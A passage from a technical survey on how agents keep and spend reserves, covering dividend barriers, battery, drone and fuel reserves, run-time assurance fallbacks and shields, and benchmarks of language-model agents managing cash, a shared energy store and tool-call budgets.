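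The formula also assumes that the insurer knows its drift and volatility. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Dividend Problem under Diffusion Model*, Bai, Gamage and colleagues (2023) train an agent on simulated runs without giving it those figures. They estimate V and V′ with separate neural networks, because the decision to pay depends on V′, and a good estimate of V can still have the wrong slope. This reduced errors in their tests. They also cut each run short to make training practical. This does little harm when the discount rate is fairly high, but with a low rate, training could miss late failures that still matter.

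### When a barrier is the wrong rule

Barriers aren't always optimal when losses come as separate claims. Loeffen proves that they are optimal for a broad class of claim sizes, including some with very heavy tails. In Loeffen's example outside that class, the best barrier is about 0.4 and fails the test for optimality when the noise level is 1.4, but it rises to about 10.5 and passes when the noise level is 2.

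Miao (2026), in *When are dividend barriers optimal?*, considers claim sizes whose hazard never falls, meaning that a claim that has reached a large size is at least as likely to stop there as a smaller one. Among these distributions, only the exponential, whose hazard is constant, makes a barrier optimal for every profitable premium, discount rate and time horizon. For any other, there is some premium and discount rate at which no barrier is optimal once the horizon is long enough, even if the barrier can change with the date and the time since the last claim.

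Miao compares exponential claims with Gamma claims, which are less often very small. Both kinds of claim average 1, premiums bring in 1.05 per unit of time, and the discount rate is 0.01. At the moment Miao examines, an insurer facing exponential claims should keep reserves of up to about 3.1. An insurer facing Gamma claims should pay out everything if it has less than about 1.6, but keep everything if it has 3.

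The reason is that a small surplus is unlikely to cover a whole claim, so it isn't worth keeping. A surplus of 0.5 covers 39% of exponential claims but only 26% of Gamma claims, whereas a surplus of 3 covers at least 95% of either. The choice matters little in this example, since keeping the 3 is worth less than 1% more than paying it out. Still, an agent that maximises discounted reward may spend the last of its reserve because too little is left to protect it. A designer who wants the agent to rebuild at that point has to add a penalty for failure to the objective or set a separate limit.

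### The point of no return

Some reserves have to be ready at a particular time. The point of no return is the last moment when the agent can still secure the reserve, or when a fallback can still succeed. The agent can find this point by working backwards from when the reserve is needed.

Suppose a battery must hold 6 units when a storm arrives at 18:00, and it can charge at 2 units an hour. It therefore needs at least 4 units at 17:00 and 2 at 16:00. The table also shows the minimum if the charger delivers only 1.5 units an hour.

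| Time | Minimum charge at 2 an hour | Minimum charge at 1.5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 6 | 6 |
| 17:00 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 16:00 | 2 | 3 |
| 15:00 | 0 | 1.5 |

An agent with 3 units at 15:00 whose routine work uses 1 unit an hour can work until 16:00. With the slower charger, it has to stop at 15:36. An agent that checks its charge only on the hour would miss 15:36, so it should assume the slowest plausible charging rate and stop at a check if the next one could come too late. The learned controllers for Tapia and colleagues' battery tended to end the day below their target, so such a test could have helped them.

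If the emergency could start at any time, the agent needs a new minimum reserve at every step. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, calculate safe battery levels for a simulated house with a solar panel, two batteries and a grid connection. The house must always be able to run for an hour if the grid goes down. Their method starts with every battery level that is acceptable at the end of that hour. It then works backward one minute at a time, finding the levels from which the house can reach an acceptable level a minute later. After 60 steps, this gives the levels that are safe now. If the agent's chosen action would leave that range, the software substitutes the closest safe action.

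Over 50 simulated days, the agent with this safeguard always stayed within the safe range, apart from rounding errors. An agent that was only penalized for leaving the range fell up to 0.67 kWh short, although its average daily cost was about 7% lower. When the researchers switched off the safeguard for the agent that had trained with it, the shortfall reached 0.40 kWh, so training alone had made it more cautious, but not enough to keep it within the range. The safeguard's calculation took at most 0.23 seconds per one-minute step. The safeguard's guarantee depends on correct limits for the forecast errors and doesn't cover an outage of more than an hour.

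### Enough energy to get home

A drone's minimum charge, like a rover's, depends on where it is. The energy for a straight flight home is roughly the distance times the power needed to fly, divided by the speed. Checking only this figure before accepting a job is risky because the job may take the drone farther from home. In *ISAC-Enabled On-Demand UAV Charging for Wireless Rechargeable Sensor Networks* (2026), a drone accepts a job only if its charge covers the flight there, the work, the flight back and a safety reserve. Otherwise, it leaves the job for the next trip.

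Suppose a drone uses 200 watts and flies at 10 metres a second. It has 50 watt-hours left and is 3 km from base, so it needs about 17 to get home. The next job is 1 km farther out and takes five minutes:

- flight to the job: 5.6 watt-hours
- work: 16.7
- flight home from there: 22.2
- safety reserve: 10

The total is about 54 watt-hours, so the drone should turn back, even though it has three times the energy it needs to get home from where it is now. A headwind of 3 metres a second on the way home from the job would require another 9.5 watt-hours, almost the entire safety reserve. The rule in *Energy Aware and Safe Path Planning for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) allows for some of this uncertainty by using a deliberate overestimate of the distance home.

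The drone may also need energy for other tasks before it lands. At sea, where charging and emergency landings are difficult, the drones in *Dynamic Task and Resource Scheduling Towards Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Network* (2026) keep enough energy to return and to upload their unfinished work so that another system can take it over.

Meeting a mobile charger adds the risk that it will be late. *RSPECT* (2025) describes an earlier planning method in which drones had to hover at the meeting point until a ground vehicle arrived. When the vehicle moved at 2.5 metres a second, up to 100% of missions broke their energy limits in some test cases. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) schedules several robots to use one moving charger at different times, and allows for errors in the charger's estimated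 position. If the central computer fails, each robot can still return safely.

Airlines divide their extra fuel into parts with different rules. A jet carries a final reserve for 30 minutes of flight, plus contingency fuel for deviations such as headwinds and detours. International standards normally require contingency fuel equal to 5% of the fuel planned for the trip. European rules also let airlines calculate it statistically, from records of how actual fuel use differed from the plan. For a trip that needs 20 tonnes, the 5% rule requires one tonne. If records show that 99% of flights on the route exceeded the plan by no more than 600 kg, the airline may be able to justify carrying less.

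Statistics work well for setting contingency fuel because every flight provides another measurement of ordinary deviations. They would be a poor basis for the final reserve, which is for situations that rarely appear in the records. Crews can use contingency fuel whenever the flight requires it, but they must declare an emergency if they expect to land with less than the final reserve.

### When to spend the reserve

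A reserve helps only if the agent releases it when a failure occurs. In the running example, an agent that holds four units but never releases them averages a loss of 3 a day, while an agent with no reserve averages a gain of 1. The Texas grid had a milder version of this problem when operators had to release some reserves by hand.

The agent should spend a unit when the damage it prevents now is greater than the unit's expected value later, which depends heavily on how long the reserve takes to refill. Suppose the agent has one unit left and faces a minor failure that will cause damage of 100 unless it spends the unit. A severe failure, which causes damage of 600 if the reserve is empty, happens on one day in 200. If refilling takes 20 days, the expected damage from having an empty reserve is about 57, so the agent should spend the unit. If refilling takes 60 days, the expected damage is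 about 156, so the agent should hold the unit and accept the minor loss. The two choices are equal when refilling takes about 36 days.

Someone should work out such thresholds before a failure, when there is time to check them. A release rule needs to state:

- which measurements trigger a release, and how long they must last
- how much the agent may use without asking anyone
- which part it must keep for a worse failure, and what would justify using that part
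- who decides if the measurements disagree, and what happens if that person doesn't answer in time

### Rebuilding after a shock

Spending and rebuilding often happen at different speeds. A shop can change a price in seconds but may wait weeks for new stock. Cho, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations*, studied this with a simulated used-car dealer that orders cars once per period and sets a price for each customer. Each decision followed either a conventional rule or a policy that kept learning, giving four versions of the dealer.

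The researchers ran each of the four versions for 3,000 periods with 30 random seeds, and every version faced the same customers and shocks. Demand shocks changed the number of customers and the kinds of cars they wanted. Supply shocks reduced and delayed deliveries. The dealer couldn't observe a shock before it began. The table shows total profit from period 450 onwards, in millions of dollars.

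| Shocks | Both by rule | Learned ordering only | Learned pricing only | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520.5 | 526.8 | 648.3 | 672.8 |
| Demand | 517.2 | 522.9 | 667.2 | 677.1 |
| Supply | 469.5 | 480.1 | 628.2 | 609.2 |
| Demand and supply | 467.3 | 480.0 | 608.7 | 664.7 |

Most of the improvement came from learned pricing. Adding learned ordering made a clear difference only when demand and supply shocks came together, raising profit by 9.2% over learned pricing alone. In the other three rows, the confidence intervals of the two best versions overlap.

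In a further test with a combined shock lasting 300 periods, the dealer that learned both decisions earned $210,100 a period during the shock, 11.8% more than with learned pricing alone. The gain from learning both exceeded the sum of the separate gains by $14,200 a period during the shock, with a confidence interval that included zero, and by $53,400 during the recovery, with an interval from $30,400 to $76,400. The evidence that the two decisions need to adapt together is therefore strongest for the recovery.

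In the combined shocks of the main experiment, the dealer that learned both decisions charged more when cars were scarce, so its stock ran down more slowly. It began the shocks with slightly fewer cars than the dealer that learned only pricing, but had more by the end. During recovery, it lost 103 sales a period for lack of stock, while the pricing-only dealer lost 111. An agent can ration a reserve similarly by requiring routine tasks to be worth more as the reserve shrinks.

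If prices change too quickly, a dealer learning at two speeds can't tell whether a good period came from its orders or its prices. Cho and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method approaches the best pair of policies if the two update sizes are matched. Their simulation is limited evidence about reserves, because the cars were ordinary stock and the researchers measured profit rather than protection against a rare failure. They also didn't test how long a dealer should wait before returning to normal.

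### Restoring routine output too early

A shock may keep reducing earnings after it ends. The dealer that learned both decisions earned $245,000 a period at the end of the combined shocks, only $109,000 at the start of recovery, and $341,000 by the end of recovery. A manager who saw the low early figures might push for more sales just when stock most needed rebuilding.

Suppose a failure has emptied a stored reserve of four units, and refilling it takes a whole day's capacity. If failures demand the same amounts as in the running example, each day without the reserve adds an expected loss of 8.4. If routine work is worth the same on any day, the agent should refill first, because it will lose a day of work whenever it refills. If urgent orders make work worth an extra 10 today, it should work first. But if one failure makes another ten times as likely for a while, the expected loss rises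 to 84 a day, and the agent should refill first despite the orders.

Returning to normal output too soon can also keep a failure going, as in Alvaro and colleagues' retry storm. An agent should resume in stages, and only after it has checked that the cause is gone and the backlog is shrinking. Setting the reserve level for resuming routine work above the level for stopping it also helps. If an agent with a four-unit reserve stops routine work at two units and resumes at three, one small task can send it back into recovery. Waiting until it has all four lets it handle some ordinary variation without stopping again.

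## Fallback controllers and when to switch to them

A fallback controller can prevent a failure only if it takes over early enough. A car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes the states that break no safety rule from the smaller set of states in which the fallback can still prevent a breach. The fallback has to take over before the agent leaves this smaller set. Like any reserve, a fallback reduces routine reward, because the main policy can't use states outside that set.

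For example, a car that can detect obstacles 40 metres ahead, brakes at 8 metres per second squared and needs half a second to react can stop within that distance only at speeds up to 21.6 metres per second. Stronger brakes, at 10 metres per second squared, would raise that limit to 23.7. An instant reaction with the original brakes would raise it to 25.3. A designer who wants more routine reward can therefore improve the fallback or speed up the switch to it, instead of accepting more risk.

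### Run-time assurance

A run-time assurance system, such as the Simplex architecture, checks the main controller's actions as it runs and overrides the unsafe ones. The main controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out while turning an F-16 hard over Arizona in May 2016. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was still shouting over the radio when an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

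The system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. It checks whether the fallback could keep the system within its limits from there.
4. If so, the proposed action goes ahead. If not, the fallback acts instead.
5. The main controller gets control back once its proposals pass the check again.

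The third step is the hardest. A designer can work out the recoverable states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback each time. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses simulation for a pendulum that has to stay roughly upright. The monitor simulates the proposed action for one step and then the fallback for up to 100 more, and rejects the action if the pendulum goes out of bounds. Simulation takes more computing, but it is hard to define the recoverable states in advance without excluding many safe ones.

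Because safety depends on the monitor and the fallback, a team can retrain the main controller without repeating the whole safety check. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the safety guarantee fails if the real system differs too much from the monitor's model. They also say the team still needs some confidence in the main controller.

### Switches, shields and filters

These systems differ in how they respond to an unsafe proposal. For example, a car's main policy might propose an acceleration of 2 when anything above 0.5 would leave too little room to brake.

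| Mechanism | Rule | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Simple switch | Use the fallback's action | Brakes at 8 |
| Shield | Block unsafe actions and let the main policy choose among the rest | Holds its speed, if its options were −8, −2, 0 and 2 |
| Minimal-change filter | Use the safe action closest to the proposal | Accelerates at 0.5 |

The filter picks the action u that minimises ‖u − u_main‖ while keeping the system recoverable. It gives up the least reward at each step, but it needs a mathematical model of how every action changes the safety margin. It makes small corrections as the system nears a limit, whereas a switch intervenes abruptly at the last moment.

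A shield can allow some risk. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a two-player version of the game Snake. At each crossing, the shield calculates the lowest achievable chance of a collision within the next 15 steps for each direction, and blocks directions whose risk is above a set limit. With a 1% limit, the shield sometimes kept the snake from its apples, which gave the opponent time to win. Agents with a 50% limit earned slightly more reward during training. A shield doesn't account for dangers beyond the steps it checks, and in this game the computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

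### Setting the switching threshold

The right threshold depends on what two kinds of mistake cost. Write F for the cost of a false alarm, which is the reward lost when the fallback takes over for no reason. Write M for the cost of a missed alarm, which is the extra loss from not switching when a failure was coming. If the chance of a failure is q, switching is worthwhile when

q × M > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F/(F + M).

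In a variant of the running example, the agent earns 6 a day from routine work. On one day in 200, a failure will cause a loss of 600 unless the fallback is in charge. The fallback earns nothing, so a false alarm loses 6. A missed failure loses 594, which is the 600 minus the 6 the agent earns by not switching. The agent should switch whenever the chance of a failure is above 1%, because 1% of 600 is 6. If the fallback works only half the time, the threshold rises to 2%.

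Most monitors produce a warning score, not an accurate probability, so someone has to decide how sensitive the alarm should be. The table compares four settings of a hypothetical monitor.

| Sensitivity | Failures caught | False alarms on ordinary days | Average daily return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Low | 60% | 0.5% | 4.75 |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 5.52 |
| High | 99% | 30% | 4.15 |

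Medium sensitivity is best, even though about 91% of its alarms are false. High sensitivity catches a few more failures, but only about one in 1,200 of the extra alarms is real, far below the 1% threshold. The same arithmetic applies when the fallback is a person, but F must then include the cost of that person's time.

### Choosing among several controllers

A system with several controllers can compare how likely each one is to fail. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (2026) on a simulated humanoid robot with two control policies, one more precise and the other better at withstanding pushes. For each policy, one model predicts the chance of avoiding a fall or similar failure over the next second, and another predicts how closely the robot will follow its instructions. The software normally compares the policies using a score that combines both predictions.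 If the current policy's predicted chance of avoiding failure stays below 90% for a few checks in a row, the software looks for a policy that meets that threshold.

With the full system, the robot survived 95.3% of hard pushes while standing. Survival fell to 58.6% when the choice of policy used neither the failure prediction nor the 90% threshold, and to 65.6% when it lacked only the threshold. Enforcing the threshold as a firm minimum therefore provided most of the protection, and including the prediction in a combined score added little. Both weakened versions switched about half as often as the full system, which suggests that they stayed with the precise policy for too long.

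Across all the walking tests, the robot survived more often with the sturdier policy alone (97.7% of the time) than with the full system (96.8%). Choosing between policies reduced the tracking error by about 5% but increased failures by more than a third. If a fall is expensive, the owner should probably use the sturdier policy all the time.

A fallback can also protect against one hazard while making another worse. In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated highway driver that had learned to drive without delays. If the next observation doesn't arrive within a set time, a rule-based driver takes over. The table shows how the risks changed when the researchers added this switch. A time to collision is "short" if it is below the 10th percentile for the learned driver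 alone, and a distance to the car ahead is "short" if it is below the median for that driver alone.

| Average delay | Short time to collision | Short distance ahead | Lane departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 10% → 10.4% | 50% → 41% | 0.6% → 4.1% |
| 0.20 s | 10% → 4.0% | 50% → 22% | 11.5% → 17.2% |
| 0.30 s | 10% → 1.3% | 50% → 14% | 28.5% → 35.7% |

The rule-based drivers reacted only to the distance and the time to collision, which may explain why the car left its lane more often. The switch may still be worthwhile when delays are long, but with short delays it made lane departures more than six times as likely and did not improve the time to collision.

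Su and colleagues chose the switching rule by modelling the system as a Markov decision process and checking which combinations of limits it could meet. The system could keep the three risks below 4%, 23% and 17.4% while also meeting a limit on a fourth measure, but it could not meet a tighter set that included limits of 3.5%, 22% and 16.9% on those risks. The software then found the mixture of four switching rules that came closest to the tighter set, with risks of 3.8%, 21.9% and 17.2%. A designer can use this kind of calculation to find out that a set of requirements is impossible before spending months on tuning.

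### Why rapid switching is dangerous

Two controllers that are each safe alone can be unsafe when a system alternates between them. For example, a vehicle might have a speed error and a steering error. Controller A removes the speed error but turns any steering error into a speed error twice as large. Controller B does the same with the two errors swapped. Either controller used alone removes all error within two steps. But if the vehicle alternates between them, starting with A and a steering error of 1, the error grows to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

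Rapid switching happens easily when two controllers have similar scores, because small changes keep reversing which one scores higher. Ye and colleagues prevent this by adding up a rival policy's advantage over time and switching only when the total is large enough. Without that rule, the number of switches in a 20-second test rose from 1.85 to 31.34. Survival barely changed, falling from 96.4% to 94.8% when the robot was pushed while walking and rising slightly when it was pushed while standing. This is good evidence that rapid switching can occur, but not that it harmed this robot. The two policies had learned from the same reward function, and controllers with less in common could interfere with each other more.

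As with refilling a reserve, the test for resuming normal work should be stricter than the test for stopping it. A minimum time in each mode also helps. Most of the waiting should come before leaving the fallback, because a delay there usually loses only routine reward, while a delay before entering it can make recovery impossible. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the robot switched to a sturdier policy within 40 milliseconds of a push and returned to the precise one about half a second later.

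### Preparing a fallback for the handover

A fallback usually takes over in a bad situation that another controller has caused, so training it from ordinary starting points prepares it poorly. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022), in *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, trained a fast main policy and a more cautious fallback to turn left across traffic. All the other drivers in training were aggressive, but in the tests some slowed down for the car. A planner simulated both policies against the ways the other drivers might behave and picked the one less likely to crash.

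The main policy alone succeeded in 49.6% of the test situations. Adding the planner and an ordinary fallback raised the success rate to 89%. When half of the fallback's training runs started from situations the main policy had reached before the crossing, the success rate rose to 100%. Successful trips then took about 12.4 steps on average, compared with 12 for the main policy alone and 14.7 for the improved fallback alone. This is a good result for a small change in training, although the test had only 200 traffic configurations and the planner knew which two driving styles were possible.

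*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a main policy for reward and a recovery policy that learns only to avoid unsafe states. The agent takes the main policy's action if the total risk of taking it and then following the recovery policy is within a budget. Otherwise, the recovery policy acts. The recovery policy doesn't have to be optimal, but a better one keeps more of the main policy's actions within the budget.

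The budget covers the whole run, so the designer has to decide how to spread it across steps. With a total risk of 1% over 50 steps, equal shares allow only 0.02% at each step. Suppose an action carries an immediate risk of 0.3%, followed by another 0.4% under the recovery policy. Equal shares would block it, even though the total of 0.7% is within the budget. Subtracting the full 0.7% after the action would leave 0.3%, which is less than the 0.4% still to come, so the next check would reject even the recovery policy's own action. Goodall and Belardinelli instead subtract only the 0.3% that the agent has already survived, which leaves about 0.7%.

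They compared their method with another shield on four small tasks in which both knew the true probabilities, and their method earned more reward on all four. On one task with a safety target of 99%, their method scored 26.3 and was safe in 99.7% of runs, while the other shield scored 19.0 and was safe in 98.5%. On another task, their method was safe in 95.1% of runs, just short of the 96% target, but the gap was about the size of the measurement error. The guarantee is much harder to obtain if the agent has to estimate the probabilities from experience. The number of times it must try every action in every state grows with the inverse square of the error it can tolerate, so halving that error requires about four times as much data. For rare failures, it could be impossible to collect enough.

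### Agents that come to depend on the fallback

If a fallback is active during training, the main policy may never learn to avoid danger on its own. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to test this and found that such dependence sometimes develops. In one set of two-dimensional spacecraft-docking tests, agents succeeded 92% of the time with the fallback and 34% without it. When the researchers penalised agents for each override, success still fell from 73% with the fallback to 46% without it. But in a three-dimensional version with the same penalty, agents succeeded 89% of the time with the fallback and 92% without it.

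Könighofer and colleagues found dependence on the shield in Snake agents that earned more by taking risks. Without a shield, an agent that had also trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games, while three agents that had trained with a shield won between 698 and 776. Penalizing blocked moves during training reduced this gap but didn't eliminate it. The two best shield-trained agents had lost 100 points for each blocked move, as much as for losing a game.

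In contrast, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning When to Act* that run-time assurance, in which a fallback controller can override the agent, improved training. Their agents stabilise simulated machines, such as a pole on a cart or a small drone, and also decide how long to wait before the next control update, since longer waits reduce communication. On three machines, agents trained with a fallback waited on average 1.27 to 1.84 times as long as agents trained without one. Each override carried a penalty of 100, and the agents could observe whether one had just happened.

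These findings conflict less than they seem, because Haroon and colleagues compared agents that always have a fallback with agents that never do. That comparison also favours the fallback in the two older studies. The docking results in this table come from tests where the designers had defined the recoverable states in advance.

| Experiment | Trained and used with a fallback | Trained with it, used without | Trained and used without |
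|---|---|---|---|
| Snake, wins in 1,000 games | 906–925 | 698–776 | 870 |
| 2D docking, with safety penalties | 88% | 89% | 68% |
| 2D docking, without safety penalties | 85% | 83% | 47% |

Success rates can hide an agent's dependence on its fallback. The docking agents seem to manage well without theirs, but those trained without penalties then docked in about 230 steps and broke a safety limit in about 155 of them. Those trained with penalties took about 700 steps and broke a limit in about one.

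The most important condition is therefore whether the fallback will always be available. If it might not be, what the agent learns from an override also matters. In one version of the pendulum test, Hamilton and colleagues recorded the fallback's correction as if the agent had chosen it, so the agent got no sign that its own proposal had been wrong. The pendulum stayed up for all 200 steps with the fallback, but for an average of 65 without it. Goodall and Belardinelli instead give each rejected action a value of zero, the lowest possible in their setting.

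The type of intervention may matter too. Hamilton and colleagues got the most reliable independent agents from a simple switch with recoverable states defined in advance, which they think is because a switch intervenes late and lets the agent explore more. The evidence on learning algorithms is less clear. In Hamilton and colleagues' tests, PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience, benefited more from a fallback than did an algorithm that reuses old experience. But PPO did badly in Haroon and colleagues' pendulum test, where it either updated as often as possible or kept triggering the fallback.

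How often a trained agent triggers its fallback is a useful measure of how much it depends on that fallback. Some of Haroon and colleagues' agents never triggered it in normal tests, so those runs would have gone the same way without it. But the rate can change with the conditions. One cart-pole agent triggered the fallback in 0.04% of steps under normal conditions and in 14% when its machine was 30% lighter.

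### What to test before deployment

A team can check for these problems in a simulator before the agent starts work:

- Run the main policy with and without the fallback from the same starting points, using agents from several training runs. Count broken limits as well as successes.
- Start the fallback from the states in which it would really take over, including the last recoverable ones, and add realistic delays.
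- Change the load, the sensors and the behaviour of other agents, and record how often the fallback acts.
- Inject missed alarms and false ones, and compare the resulting losses with the costs used to set the threshold.
- Keep the system close to the threshold for a long time and count the switches.
- Measure hazards that the fallback was not designed for, such as lane departures.
- Disable the fallback during routine work. If the main policy is unsafe without it, the agent needs a way to detect the loss and stop safely, and that stop must not depend on the same fallback.

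## Money, tokens and human attention in language-model agents

Most language-model agents get a goal, some tools and a balance, and decide for themselves how much to hold in reserve. Recent experiments test how well they do this with cash, a store of energy shared by several agents, and the tokens and tool calls they use to work.

### Cash in a simulated shop

*E-Commerce Bench* gives an agent ¥100,000 and one year on a simulated Chinese online marketplace. The agent can run up to four stores at once. It bargains with suppliers, pays for stock in advance, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year plus sales revenue it hasn't yet received. Unsold stock doesn't count. The run ends in bankruptcy if the agent's bank balance is negative ten mornings in a row.

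The agent needs a cash reserve because it pays its costs long before its orders bring in money. In one example, an order for 40 items costs ¥2,447 on the day the agent places it and brings in its first cash on day 16. Opening four stores and running them for 16 days costs at most about ¥10,300, excluding storage and freight. An agent that keeps a little over a tenth of its starting money can therefore cover these charges and spend most of the rest on stock.

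Eighteen models each ran the year five times. Of the 90 runs, 17 went overdrawn at least once, and ten of those ended in bankruptcy. Four models accounted for all ten bankruptcies. The table shows seven of the 18 models.

| Model | Average final assets | Largest fall, as a share of peak assets | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 28% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 14% | 0 of 5 |
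| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 59% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 13% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM 5.2 (high effort) | ¥301,000 | 13% | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ¥130,000 | 69% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 98% | 4 of 5 |

GPT-5.5 came third on average even though two of its five runs went bankrupt. It might be a reasonable choice over Claude Opus 4.8 for someone with a hundred shops, but probably not for someone with only one.

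Agents usually went bankrupt because they bought stock they couldn't sell. But on 66 of the 177 overdrawn days, the agent had enough in reserve in its platform wallet to cover the shortfall and hadn't transferred it to the bank. No tool showed how many mornings in a row an agent had been overdrawn, so agents couldn't look up how close they were to bankruptcy.

The paper concludes from two comparisons that large cash buffers protect a business but limit its growth. Three models kept their bank balances at or above ¥15,000 throughout, much as a barrier rule would require, and finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two highest earners held the smallest average buffers of the 14 models that never went bankrupt.

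This is weak evidence for both halves of the conclusion. Eleven models avoided bankruptcy without always keeping ¥15,000 in the bank, so a buffer that large wasn't necessary. A model that predicts its cash flow well can both earn more and manage with less cash, so the small buffers may not have caused the high earnings. A better test would give the same model several minimum balances.

### Saving without earning

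Protecting cash worked badly in a second business simulation. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents $1 million and a software company to run for 500 days. A run ended if cash fell below zero. Sixteen models had three runs each, and 25 of the 48 ended in bankruptcy.

Only three models avoided bankruptcy in every run, and they lost most of their starting money even in their best runs. Qwen 3.7 Max finished its best run with about $365,000, Gemini 3.5 Flash with $75,000 and Kimi K2.6 with $44,000. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its runs but finished the other with $11.3 million. Claude Fable 5 had the best result, $12.6 million, but went bankrupt in one run.

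The agents' notes suggest one reason for these differences. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and finished with about $71,000. Claude Fable 5 kept changing its plan until late in the run. A reserve can carry a business through a temporary loss, but a company that earns less than it spends will eventually use up any reserve. Survival and caution with cash are therefore poor guides to success in this simulation.

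That is an inference from a few runs, all with the same random seed, and the researchers did not vary how cautious a given model was. They also tested a simple program without a language model. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated its spending on a few customer groups and adjusted capacity to recent use. It finished with $15.8 million, more than any of the models, although the researchers had tuned its settings in the same simulator.

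### A reserve that several agents share

Holding back is harder when other agents can take whatever one agent leaves. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of the same model in charge of four electricity users that share an energy store. Each user needs 10 kWh a night and has 7.25 kWh left over from its own daytime supply, so together they need 11 kWh a night from the store. If the store runs short, they must buy power from the grid.

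Each agent is instructed to keep its own user supplied throughout the run. It is warned that heavy use can reduce the store's future capacity for everyone, but it isn't told to preserve that capacity. The agents can't communicate. They can switch off some of their demand, store spare daytime energy or request less from the store.

The store holds up to 60 kWh and refills in the way a fish population recovers. Each day it gains

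rS(1 − S/60),

where S is the energy in the store and r is the refill rate. The gain is largest when the store is half full. The researchers kept demand the same and changed only r. In the table, the gap is the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a share of that level. The ranges cover three models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

| Condition | Largest daily refill | Nightly need | Average gap |
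|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% |
| Exact balance | 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0–0.5% |
| Scarcity | 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 13–36% |
| Greater scarcity | 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39–58% |

Each model had ten 24-round runs in each condition. Under the greatest scarcity, the store ran almost empty in 29 of the 30 runs. The agents protected their supply early on but made 93–99% of their grid purchases in the second half of the run.

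The agents could have avoided this by each cutting nightly demand by about 5%, which would have kept the store close to half full, ignoring wear. Even under the greatest scarcity, need exceeded the largest refill by only 1.83 kWh a night. Without a cut, the shortfall grows, because an emptier store refills more slowly. The store gains 9.2 kWh a day when it holds 30 kWh, 8.1 kWh when it holds 20 and 5.1 kWh when it holds 10.

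The researchers searched for good policies under the same rules and confirmed that the store could be preserved. A single fixed policy for all four users kept it at least half full. Four separate optimisers, each maximising only its own supply, also did this when their discount factor was 0.95 per round. At 0.90, they drained the store about as far as the language models did.

Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The language models behaved as if future supply mattered little, but the experiment can't show whether this was because they planned poorly, misunderstood how the store refills or failed to coordinate. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 46% to 10%, but made no clear difference for the other two models.

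The evidence covers three model families, one set of instructions and a store that doesn't refill the way a real battery does. Communication between agents might also change the outcome. But the amount that agents can safely withdraw is easy to calculate, so a designer could have the store's controller enforce it, though the study didn't test this or any other remedy. In the greatest scarcity, this limit would be about 2.3 kWh per user when the store is half full, and less when it is emptier.

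### How much is left and how much the task needs

An agent can hold back tokens or tool calls only if it knows how many it has left and can estimate how many it still needs. The count is easy to provide. Liu and colleagues gave search agents a running count of their remaining tool calls and tested them on questions whose answers are hard to find online. With a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits but no count, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.6% of the questions correctly and used only 14 searches on average. With the count and a limit of ten searches and ten page visits, it answered 12.8% correctly and cost 31% less.

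However, the count led the agent to use more of its allowance. At the same limit of ten, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8% and the cost per question rose from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. Using more makes sense when unused calls have no value after the question, but it doesn't show that the agent would save any for a failure. A fuller version, BATS, checks each proposed answer and decides, based on its remaining budget, whether to pursue the same approach further or try another. It doesn't keep a reserve either, because it continues until one of its budgets runs out.

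Estimating future needs is much harder. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and warehouse management. The test worked as follows:

1. Let the agent attempt a task and record what it spends.
2. Go back to each step of the recording and show the agent only what had happened by then.
3. Ask for a range that should contain the remaining cost, or a statement that the task is now impossible.
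4. Compare the answer with what happened.

All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, in all four kinds of task. Even the best combination of model and task, Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task, gave a range containing the true cost only half the time. Models that were better at a task did not always give better estimates. On web research, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges.

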